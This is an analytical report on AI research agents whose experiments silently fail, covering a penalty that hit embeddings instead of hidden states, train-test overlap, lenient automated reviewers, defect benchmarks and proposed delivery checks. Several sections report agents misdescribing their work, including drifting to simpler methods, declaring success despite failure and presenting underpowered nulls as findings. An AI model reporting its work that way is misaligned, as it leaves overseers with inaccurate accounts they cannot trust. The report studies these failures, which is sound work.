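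The network in the paper is an LSTM. It reads a sequence of characters one at a time and updates a vector called the hidden state after each one. The network looks up each character's vector in an embedding table and passes it to the LSTM. A final layer turns the last hidden state into a number, the predicted answer.

According to the text, the intervention is a penalty on large changes in the hidden state:

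L = L_main + λ × (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖²

L_main is the ordinary prediction error, hₜ is the hidden state after character t, T is the number of characters, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The paper argues that a state that changes little from step to step will form additive representations, a simple kind of compositionality. Raising λ made the penalty smaller, but accuracy stayed at about 84% or fell. The paper concludes that such a penalty may not be enough to improve compositional generalisation.

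The code, which Yamada and colleagues reproduce, instead looks up the vectors for each sum's characters in the embedding table and stores them in a variable called `hidden_states`. It calculates the penalty from that variable, multiplies it by λ and adds it to the prediction error. Despite the variable's name, the penalty never uses the LSTM's hidden states. The name may also explain the error in the text, since a model that wrote the paper from the code or its summaries would have had the words "hidden states" in its input where the penalty is described.

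### Why the penalty sends no gradient to the LSTM

Let E be the embedding table, θ the LSTM's weights and xₜ the character at position t. Apart from a constant factor, the penalty in the code is

P = Σₜ ‖E[xₜ₊₁] − E[xₜ]‖².

θ does not appear in this formula, so the gradient of P with respect to θ is zero. For the LSTM's weights, the gradient of the total loss is therefore

∂L/∂θ = ∂L_main/∂θ + λ × 0.

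If the penalty used the hidden states, as stated in the text, its gradient would reach the LSTM's weights at every step and continue back to the embedding table, because each hidden state depends on the previous one, the current embedding and θ.

In the first training step, two runs from the same seed give the LSTM exactly the same update whether λ is 0 or 1, and only the table's update differs. From the second step onwards, the LSTM reads slightly different vectors from the table, so its gradient from the prediction error differs too. The penalty can influence the LSTM only through these vectors.

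For the sum `3+4`, the penalty is ‖E[+] − E[3]‖² + ‖E[4] − E[+]‖². Every sum of this length consists of a digit, an operator and a digit, so the penalty always pulls digit and operator vectors together. It reaches zero when all the vectors are equal, and a network with those vectors could not distinguish 3 from 4.

The penalty can also shrink without any change in the network's answers. The LSTM multiplies each embedding e by a matrix W and adds a bias b. Suppose someone takes a trained network and moves every embedding towards a common point m, so that its distance from m is a tenth of what it was. If they also multiply W by ten and subtract 9Wm from b, the LSTM receives the same value as before for every character:

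10W(m + (e − m)/10) + b − 9Wm = We + b.

The network now gives the same answer to every question, but the penalty is 100 times smaller. A plot of the penalty falling as λ rises therefore doesn't show that the network processes sums any differently.

The penalty was also weaker than the paper's formula implies. The formula sums the squared differences over a vector's entries, while the code averages them. The printed code uses 64 entries by default, so its penalty is 1/64 of the formula's for the same vectors, and a λ of 0.1 in the code corresponds to about 0.0016 in the formula. PyTorch starts embeddings as random numbers with a variance of 1, so the code's penalty is about 2 at first and adds 0.2 to the loss at that λ. The prediction error for a mixture of single-digit sums and products starts at around 560 if the network's first answers are near zero. The penalty matters more later, when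 the prediction error is small.

The intervention was misplaced but not a pure no-op, because deleting it would change the embedding table and probably some of the answers. Nobody has shown that the mistake caused the null result. Yamada and colleagues suggest an additional experiment that applies the penalty to the hidden states, but don't report running it.

### Test questions from the training data

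The experiment had another fault that would have hidden a real benefit. According to the paper, none of the 200 test sums appeared among the 1,000 training sums. But Yamada and colleagues generated the data ten times and found that, on average, about 57% of the test sums were also in the training set.

The true share is probably much higher. The printed code draws two digits from 1 to 9 and an operator. With addition and multiplication, there are only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible sums. The probability that a given sum is missing from 1,000 random draws is

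(161/162)^1000 = 0.002,

so about 99.8% of the test questions should also be in the training data. With all four operators the figure would still be about 95%.

The check probably got 57% by counting each shared sum once and dividing by all 200 test questions, many of which were repeats. Drawing 200 times at random from 162 sums gives about 115 distinct sums, and 115/200 is 57.5%.

A test like this mostly measures how well the network has learned the sums it trained on and hardly measures how it handles new combinations, so a penalty on the right vectors would not have fixed the experiment. Yamada and colleagues also suspected the task was too easy. They reran two versions of the network with the numbers 10 to 19 in place of 1 to 9. The plain LSTM's score fell from 85% to 0%, and the score of a version with attention fell from 100% to 56%.

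Those figures show a mistake in the opposite direction. Attention raised accuracy on the original task from about 85% to 100%, but the paper's text and caption describe the two networks as performing similarly. The paper also plays down the effect of larger embeddings, which improved accuracy until it levelled off. The system's writing prompt described negative findings as valid contributions to this workshop, which may have encouraged the system to describe gains as null results, though one paper isn't enough evidence to establish this.

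### How people judged the result

The three reviewers gave the paper 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. The reviewer who gave it a 7 described the method as a penalty on changes in the hidden state and wrote that the term "appears to be working", although it did not improve accuracy. The reviewer had some reason to think so, because the paper plots the penalty falling as λ rises. The plot looks like a manipulation check, but the penalty it shows is computed on the embeddings, not the hidden states.

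In the other published review, the reviewer gave the paper a 6, praised its fit with the workshop's theme, and reported a confidence of 2 on a scale where 4 means "confident but not absolutely certain". Both reviewers wanted broader experiments, but neither asked for evidence that the penalty had changed the LSTM. The reviewer who gave the 7 also wanted more intuition for why the penalty should help.

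Sakana AI's team read the code and found the mismatch and the overlap, but still considered the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop. Much of their advice on the penalty was to fix the wording by writing e instead of h for embeddings and stating which vectors the penalty uses. Those changes would make the description accurate, but the paper would then report that pulling the vector for 3 towards the vector for a plus sign does not improve arithmetic, and few people would have expected it to.

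This case is the best evidence that the fault lies in how people judge null results. The code review had already found the misplaced penalty, so nobody needed a better tool to detect it. The reviewers who knew about the penalty still treated the null as a result with an unclear description.

A later account of the system in *Nature* makes this more puzzling. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) say that the team chose its submissions partly by checking whether the code "correctly implemented the proposed idea". The paper may have passed this check because the proposal mentioned only the network's "internal representations", which can include embeddings. In that case, the code matched the proposal but not the paper.

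The paper's warmest and harshest critics were looking at different things. A researcher who annotated the paper gave it 2 out of 10 in *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI Scientists*, a post on the blog Idle Words. The blogger points out that a network could satisfy the penalty perfectly by keeping its hidden state constant, but it would then ignore its input. According to a note on the annotated copy, arithmetic is also a poor task for the idea, because `3+400` should move the hidden state further than `3+4`. The blogger also noticed the confusion over embeddings and thought that version made even less sense.

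If the blogger is right, a correctly placed penalty would probably have failed as well. The paper's conclusion might then be true, though its experiment is almost no evidence for it. The blogger blames the paper's acceptance on the lower standards of workshops and on reviewers with too many papers to read. Both explanations are plausible, and the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

The organisers never made a final decision on accepting the paper, because the team had agreed in advance to withdraw any successful submission. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected it, but Lu and colleagues report that the organisers considered acceptance very likely.

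However, the workshop rejected one of the system's other two papers, which concluded that standard remedies for mislabelled training data barely improve a model's calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy). Yamada and colleagues point out that the figure offered as evidence compares two network designs and contains no results for the remedies.

### A rule that passes a no-op

The AI Scientist-v2 also has an automatic judge at an earlier stage. It searches through many versions of an experiment, each with its own code and results, and labels each version "buggy" or "non-buggy" as follows:

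1. A language model writes a plan and the code.
2. The system runs the code. If the program raises an error, the version is buggy.
3. If the program finishes, the system plots the saved results and gives the plots to a model that can read images.
4. If that model objects to a plot, for example because it lacks a legend, the version is buggy. Otherwise it is non-buggy.

The system tries to debug buggy versions using the recorded error or criticism, and it refines the others to improve their performance. A language model then chooses the best version to carry into the next stage.

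| Fault in the experiment | Raises an error | Likely to spoil a plot | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The program divides by zero | Yes | No plot exists | Buggy |
| A plot has no legend | No | Yes | Buggy |
| The instruction never reaches the prompt | No | No | Non-buggy |
| The penalty uses the embeddings | No | No | Non-buggy |

An experiment can therefore be sent back for repair because a plot lacks a legend, but not because the intervention never took effect. The image model might flag two curves that coincide exactly, but noise between separate runs usually keeps them from coinciding.

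The system also stores a language model's comments on each run. In the *Nature* version, these include a code critique from OpenAI's o3 model. A good critique could point out that a penalty uses the wrong vectors, but neither account describes these comments as deciding the label. The accepted paper came from an earlier set-up with different models, so its code may never have received such a critique.

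Later stages can make a false null look better supported. The system repeats its best experiments with different seeds and reports the average and the spread. If the intervention never took effect in the original run, it won't in the repeats either, so the final plot shows a small, consistent difference with error bars. In the ablation stage, removing a part that never worked makes no difference, and the paper can then report that the part is unimportant.

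One rule does respond to short running times, which can be a symptom of a skipped computation. If experiments in the main research stage finish much faster than their time limit, the system suggests making them more complex, but the computation would still be missing.

Lu and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer, which reads the PDF of a finished paper and recommends acceptance or rejection, and they use its scores to show that newer models write better papers. They tested it on human-written papers with known decisions. Among papers from 2025, which its underlying model couldn't have seen in training, it accepted 52% of those that the conference had rejected. The comparable figure for human reviewers was 17%, though it comes from a different conference. The Automated Reviewer is therefore lenient in general, and because it never sees the code, it can't catch a no-op that the text describes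 as a working intervention. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea among their system's common failures.

### Agents that settle for a weak negative

The AI Scientist-v2 used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the code for its workshop paper, and models have improved a great deal since. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger agent in what they call shadow evaluations. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then asked original authors to review the results. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 for model calls.

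The agents did all the engineering themselves, but both papers were clearly rejected, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. One of the main reasons was that the agents "presented underpowered negative results as substantive findings". An underpowered experiment is too small to detect a real effect reliably.

For one question, the agent had to build a detector that warns when a particular kind of model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. It tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With 110 hours left before its original deadline, it stopped looking and wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model could not help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent's own automated review made nearly the same objection, that a null result for six hand-designed measures does not show that no advantage exists.

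The other question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. It had hoped to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviours, but dropped this aim after one early test was negative. It then used much more computing power to show that the negative result held for several other models.

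If the early test in that sequence had contained a no-op, the repeats would probably have used similar code, and each one would have added apparent support for the null. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of this. Their evidence is about weak experiments and doesn't show that any of the agents' interventions failed to take effect.

With 50 questions per condition instead of 500, the standard error of the difference in the arithmetic experiment is 9.2 points, and a true gain of 8 points passes the significance test about one time in seven instead of four times in five. An agent that drops an idea after one test of that size will reject most of its good ideas, even if its code is correct.

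Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' automated reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded to its criticism mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. These edits made the papers more honest but didn't change the experiments, so a test that was too small or faulty would have stayed that way.

When a repeat of the detector study on a second model seemed to overturn the negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The agent was right to check, but the published timeline, which is only a summary, lists no similar check on the six early failures. An agent that looks for errors only when a result contradicts its conclusion is as likely to keep a false null as a true one.

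Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two questions, that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own research. The agents also had to deliver a paper and had no way to report that they had failed to answer the question, which may have pushed them towards negative conclusions. A further run of the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different agent program, produced another negative result from experiments that were too small. The team reviewed the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more attractive.

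Other agents hold on to positive claims too long, unlike those in the shadow evaluations, which gave them up too early. Trehan and Chopra, of the research group Lossfunk, listed recurring failures in the four attempts described at the start of this report. One is implementation drift, in which the coding agent switches to a simpler method when the planned one proves difficult, as when it replaced the tree search. Another is declaring success despite obvious failure. Whether an agent gives up a positive claim too early or holds on to it too long, it can finish its paper without finding out whether the planned experiment took place.

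If a pipeline marks an experiment as complete whenever a results file exists, its list of completed runs can include runs that a time limit stopped before the intervention began. An agent that reads only that list will then treat those runs as tests of the idea.

### When the null is true

One reply is that null results are often correct. Most new ideas in machine learning don't beat a good baseline, and methods such as steering often fail even when researchers apply them properly. A researcher who treats every null result as a likely bug will waste a lot of time on ideas that don't work.

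Journals and conferences are already biased against null results. Sakana AI defends its choice of workshop by arguing that researchers tend to focus on successful experiments and that the field would benefit from seeing the unsuccessful ones too. If researchers reporting negative results had to prove that their interventions took effect, while those reporting positive results did not, even fewer negative results would appear.

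Doubting only unwelcome results also creates false positives. Suppose that the instruction to check each calculation is useless. A researcher who believes in it responds to each flat score by looking for a bug, editing the code and running both conditions again, and stops at the first significant gain. Each attempt has a 2.5% chance of producing such a gain by luck. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one is

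1 − 0.975^10 = 22%.

This kind of search also misses bugs that raise the score. Suppose one program in ten contains a bug that adds 3 points, and another one in ten contains a bug that removes 3. If researchers look for bugs only after disappointing scores, they will fix the bugs that lower scores and leave the ones that raise them. The average result will then be 0.3 points too high, whereas the errors would have cancelled out if no bugs had been fixed.

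Supporters of this view can accept all of that and still ask for better judgement, as long as they ask the same of every result. Before seeing any score, researchers could decide to report how many prompts in each condition contained the instruction. For the LSTM, they could measure how far the hidden states move between characters, with and without the penalty. Because they would take these measurements whatever the score, they would get no extra chance at a lucky gain, and the measurements would take no more work for a negative paper than for a positive one.

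## Where the three views disagree

People who blame the code, the design, or the way researchers judge null results would probably all tell the researcher with the 500 arithmetic questions to print the prompts. They would disagree about whether a laboratory whose agents run 300 experiments a month should put its effort into reviewing every program, measuring whether the intervention was delivered in every run, or setting stricter rules for accepting a null result. The best choice depends on how often agents' experiments contain a no-op, whether newer agents will find the fault themselves, and how much effort each check takes.

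### How often interventions go unapplied

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 461 research tasks from 51 papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. For each task, the agent got a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code without the relevant scripts. It then had 40 minutes to design, write and run the experiment and draw a conclusion. With models from early 2025, the best pairing of agent and model got 0.5% of its checked tasks entirely right.

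A language model sorted the faults in these attempts into types within each phase of the work, and the published percentages are shares of the faults in one phase, not shares of experiments. In the execution phase, 29.38% of the faults were errors in the software environment, 23.84% were script or file errors, and 11.9% were missing dependencies. Faults like these usually stop a program with an error message.

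The figure closest to this report's subject is the 0.33% of implementation-phase faults in which a program hard-coded settings that the original loaded from a file. The smallest entries for that phase are 0.11%, so if each of those represents one case, 0.33% represents three. Even those three may not be no-ops, because a hard-coded value is harmless if it is correct, and it disables an intervention only if the experiment was meant to vary that setting.

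Silent faults could be common even though many programs crash. The most common fault in the implementation phase, at 39.71%, is a missing essential component, and a program can often run without one. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent OpenHands produced code that ran in 78 of 235 checked tasks, but only 35 of those 78 programs were adequate implementations. Kon and colleagues don't report how many of the other 43 left out the tested change.

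Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code) write 117 papers on 13 computer-science topics. Two team members compared each paper with its code, logs and result files. In 28 papers (23.9%), what the agent ran differed from what it had planned. For example, the code might lack a planned baseline, or the agent might never have run a planned ablation. These omissions differ from no-ops because an ablation that never ran normally leaves no result, while a no-op leaves an ordinary-looking score.

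Their "setting mismatch" category is closer to interventions that never take effect. It covers papers that claim to use components missing from the code, or that report hyperparameters different from those in the configuration. But the rates they discuss also include cases where reported numbers don't match the output files.

| Figure | Share of what | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.33% (Kon and colleagues) | Faults in the implementation phase | Settings written into the code instead of loaded from a file |
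| 39.71% (Kon and colleagues) | Faults in the implementation phase | An essential component is missing |
| 29.38% (Kon and colleagues) | Faults in the execution phase | Wrong software environment or dependency |
| 23.9% (Zhang and colleagues) | 117 papers | What the agent ran differs from the plan or the paper |
| 5%, 31% and 77% (Zhang and colleagues) | 39 papers each by Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code | Numbers or settings in the paper don't match the files |

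Neither study has a category for an intervention that was in the code, ran and changed nothing. The audit by Zhang and colleagues would also tend to miss such a case, because it checks for conflicts between the paper and the files. If the instruction never reaches the arithmetic prompts, the paper and the results file still both give 70.6% and the code still contains the instruction, so there is no conflict to find. Chen and colleagues found that 18 of 25 modules were idle, but in a single repository, so their count can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

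Zhang and colleagues have released all 117 papers with their code and logs, which would be a good starting point for a real count of interventions that never take effect. The agents planned an average of 9.8 experiments per paper, or about 1,150 in all. A researcher could draw a random sample of the experiments that ran, delete the intervention from each, and count how many still compute the same thing on a few fixed inputs. The nine papers with "negative" in their titles are a natural place to look first, but the sample should also include experiments that found a gain, because an intervention that does nothing will still appear to help half the time.

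If the true rate were 5%, the researcher would need about 460 independent experiments to estimate it to within two percentage points. In practice the number would be higher, because experiments in the same paper share code and therefore faults. A smaller sample could still rule out a high rate. If a check of 117 independent experiments found zero no-ops, the rate would probably be below 2.6%.

### Whether stronger agents will notice

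Coding agents have improved quickly, so a laboratory might reasonably expect the problem to disappear. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar expectation on 212 pairs of changes collected from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first change did what it was meant to do but introduced a defect, which the second change repaired, typically about three months later.

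An agent received the project and a description of the first task, with no hint of the defect. Hidden tests then checked whether it had completed the task and whether its code avoided the defect. Across 11 models, agents completed the task in 60.7% of cases on average, but completed it and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both in 24.5%.

One of the defects works much like a no-op. In one task, the agent had to reorder two steps in a library that builds Python classes from lists of fields. Users often supplied those fields as a generator, a Python object that can be read only once. After the reordering, the library read the generator twice, and the second read returned nothing. The fix took one line, but all 11 models missed the problem.

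Results for the three newest commercial models that Patel and colleagues tested also show how much performance depends on the request. In the table, the first three columns of figures give the share of tasks in which the agent completed the original task and avoided the defect. The last column gives the share of defects the agent repaired when the task description named them.

| Model | Not asked to look | Told in advance to consider edge cases | Asked to review its finished code | Told what the defect was |
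| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.4% | 31.6% | 24.1% | 94.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.5% | 32.5% | 35.8% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.0% | 13.7% | 18.4% | 86.3% |

The last column overstates how well the agents would do on the whole task, because they only had to make the repair and not the original change as well. The five models that Patel and colleagues tested this way averaged 91% on repairs and 74.5% on original tasks. If the two were independent, agents that knew about both would succeed at both about 68% of the time. Without a hint, they succeeded 20% of the time, so most of the gap seems to come from failing to recognise the defect.

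Asking agents to look for faults helped the two stronger models, but review also led agents to make further edits that broke working code. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 84.4% of the original tasks without review and 69.8% with it. An agent that reviews a sound experiment could damage it in the same way.

A model's skill at the stated task was a poor guide to whether it would avoid the defect. Qwen3.5-27B, the weakest model, completed 39 of the 212 tasks and avoided the defect in 13 of those (33%). Claude Opus 5 completed 165 and avoided it in 52 (32%). Qwen probably solved the easier tasks, where the defects may also have been easier to avoid, so these figures don't prove that the two models are equally good at avoiding defects. But they give a laboratory little reason to assume that an agent that finishes more experiments will make fewer silent mistakes in each.

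These results come from ordinary software, and agents may be better or worse at noticing no-ops in experiments. A typical defect in the benchmark affects an unusual case that the task description didn't mention, while a no-op defeats the purpose of the experiment, so an agent might notice it more easily. But agents did worse on silent defects, where the code runs and returns a wrong answer (12.5%), than on defects that raise an error (18.5%). The benchmark also contains only defects that somebody eventually reported, and a model can pass the hidden tests without noticing a problem if it happened to write the code differently.

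A second model can check the agent's work instead. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to read each action a coding agent proposes before the action runs. The small model allows the action, sends it back with advice, or pauses the agent to ask a person. In one example, the agent had to stop Sphinx, a program that builds documentation, from warning about missing documents that an extension would generate later. The agent proposed a new branch that contained only `pass`, so Sphinx would still have reached the old warning.

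The second model blocked the edit and returned a request for a correction. The agent then moved its check ahead of the code that produces the warning. The repaired program passed the test for the new behaviour and all nine tests of existing behaviour. The same agent failed the task in a run without the second model.

This case, chosen for illustration, came from a set of 50 tasks in which the second model intervened 242 times. Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of these interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. The number of solved tasks rose from 15 to 22, with eight newly solved and one no longer solved, a change that is somewhat unlikely to be due to chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger agent, the number rose from 30 to 33, which could easily be chance.

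The empty branch was also a favourable case, because the whole fault was visible in one edit, as a dropped argument would be. If a hosted service ignored `temperature`, the second model would have no fault to find, because it checks the edit before anything runs and the edit is correct.

To find out whether stronger agents make fewer of these errors, researchers could have several generations of models build the same experiments, chosen so that an obvious first attempt produces a no-op. One experiment might use a service that ignores a setting, and another a library whose layers no longer return tuples. Some agents would get only the research question, some would also be told to check that the intervention takes effect, and some would be told what the fault is. The researchers would record separately how often the first version of the code contained the no-op and how often the agent found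 it before reporting a result. A model that rarely makes the error and a model that makes it and then repairs it could produce equally good papers, but only the second would benefit from better checks.

### What each check costs over hundreds of experiments

The steering version of the arithmetic experiment takes 12,600 passes through the model per condition, or 25,200 in all, which gives a sense of how much compute each check needs.

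Reading the code requires none of those passes, but it takes time. A person who spent half an hour on each of 300 experiments would need 150 hours, so in practice another model would have to do most of the reading. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, the agents' reviews of their own work took 3% to 8% of the total time. Claude Code spent 13 hours on an average paper, so its reviews took about an hour at most, though they covered ideas and prose as well as code. Reading every action before it runs takes more computation. The second model used by Zhao and colleagues raised the total number of tokens processed per task by 58% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reusing stored calculations between steps cut the second model's tokens by only 22%, and the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18.

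Measuring delivery takes very little compute once someone has written the measurement. Comparing the next-token scores on one fixed batch takes three passes, so a laboratory with 300 such experiments would spend 900 passes on checks and about 7.6 million on the experiments. Storing the prompts or counting calls to a hook takes no extra passes. The effort goes into writing a suitable measurement for each kind of intervention and working out what it should show. A positive control takes much more compute, because a full third condition adds 50% to the computing.

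Repeating both conditions once doubles the computing. Experiments took between 67% and 83% of the agents' time in the runs by Zhang and colleagues, so repeating every experiment once would add at least 8.7 hours to an average Claude Code paper.

| Check | Extra computing | What it finds | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the code | None for the experiment, plus the reader's time or tokens | Dropped arguments, misspelt keys, hooks without a `return` | Ignored requests to hosted services, rounding, vectors that are too small |
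| Measuring delivery | 3 passes in 25,200 for a fixed batch | Most faults before the point of measurement, whatever their cause | Faults after that point, such as scoring an old file, and changes delivered to the wrong target |
| Repeating runs | 100% for one repeat | Lucky gains | No-ops that look like true null results |

Repetition takes the most resources, and every repeat contains the same fault. Four runs per condition would reduce the standard error of the difference from 2.9 points to about 1.45. If an intervention that never took effect had gained 3 points by luck, the gain would then probably shrink towards zero. That corrects the false gain, but the laboratory would wrongly conclude, with more evidence, that the intervention doesn't work. Repeats are still necessary for measuring small effects, so a laboratory can't simply drop them and use the resources for delivery checks.

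The choice between reading the code and measuring delivery is harder. I think measuring is better for settings, prompts and steering, because one measurement can catch failures with many different causes and takes little work. The case for measuring is weaker for an intervention like the penalty on hidden states, where measuring the variable called `hidden_states` would have confirmed the wrong thing and someone reading the code could have found the mistake. None of these studies compares the two checks on the same experiments, so I am judging from how the faults arise.

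### Planting no-ops to compare the checks

Researchers could settle the comparison by planting known no-ops among sound experiments and counting how many each check finds. They would start with 400 experiments written by agents and run each one without its intervention to confirm that the intervention changes the computation. In 200 of them, they would introduce a fault from one of the families described above, such as a setting that the program never reads, a hook that edits an empty slice, or an adapter that never loads. Some faults should affect only some of the trials, because a check that compares only one prompt could miss them.

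Before using a planted experiment, the researchers would delete the intervention and confirm that nothing changes (or, for a partial fault, that only the intended trials change). They would also check that the program finishes without an error, since a crash would make the test too easy.

Half of the 200 sound experiments should contain an intervention that works, and half should contain one that takes effect but doesn't change the score. If every sound experiment showed a gain, a check that flagged every experiment without a gain would look perfect, and repeating runs would look much better than it is.

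Each check would then run on all 400 experiments with no information about which contained faults, and the researchers would record the tokens, computing and time it used. The most important measurements would be d, the share of planted no-ops that the check flags, and f, the share of sound experiments that it flags by mistake. With 200 planted faults, checks that find 80% and 70% of them would differ by about 2.3 standard errors. With 100, the difference would be 1.6 standard errors, and the test might not distinguish the two checks.

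Half of the planted set contains faults, which is probably far more than in real work. If a share q of real experiments contain a no-op, the share of flagged experiments that really contain one is

qd / (qd + (1 − q)f).

Take a laboratory with 300 experiments, of which 5% (an invented figure) contain a no-op, and a check that finds 80% of them.

| Sound experiments flagged by mistake (f) | No-ops found | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
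| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 12 | 3 | 81% |
| 5% | 12 | 14 | 46% |
| 10% | 12 | 29 | 30% |

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the laboratory would investigate 41 experiments to find 12 faults. Agents would do much of that work, and Patel and colleagues' results suggest that they would break some sound experiments. The test should therefore also count how many flagged experiments still work after the agent has tried to repair them.

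People can only plant faults they already know about, and an agent might recognise an artificial edit by its style. Patel and colleagues avoided both problems by collecting real defects that programmers had introduced and later repaired, and the same method could work for experiments. Many research projects have a public version history. If a change is described as "pass the flag to the trainer", an earlier experiment may have run without its intervention, and the version just before the change would be a natural test case. This collection would still miss no-ops that nobody has found, so the random sample of agents' experiments would have to supply some of those.

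Neither kind of fault would test the view that people and agents fail to question null results, because in this design every check runs on every experiment. To test that view, another group of agents could choose when to run the same checks. If they checked most of their surprising gains but few of their flat results, as the agent in Kirgis and colleagues' detector study seems to have done, a check that used fewer resources or was more accurate would help little until something made them run it on flat results.
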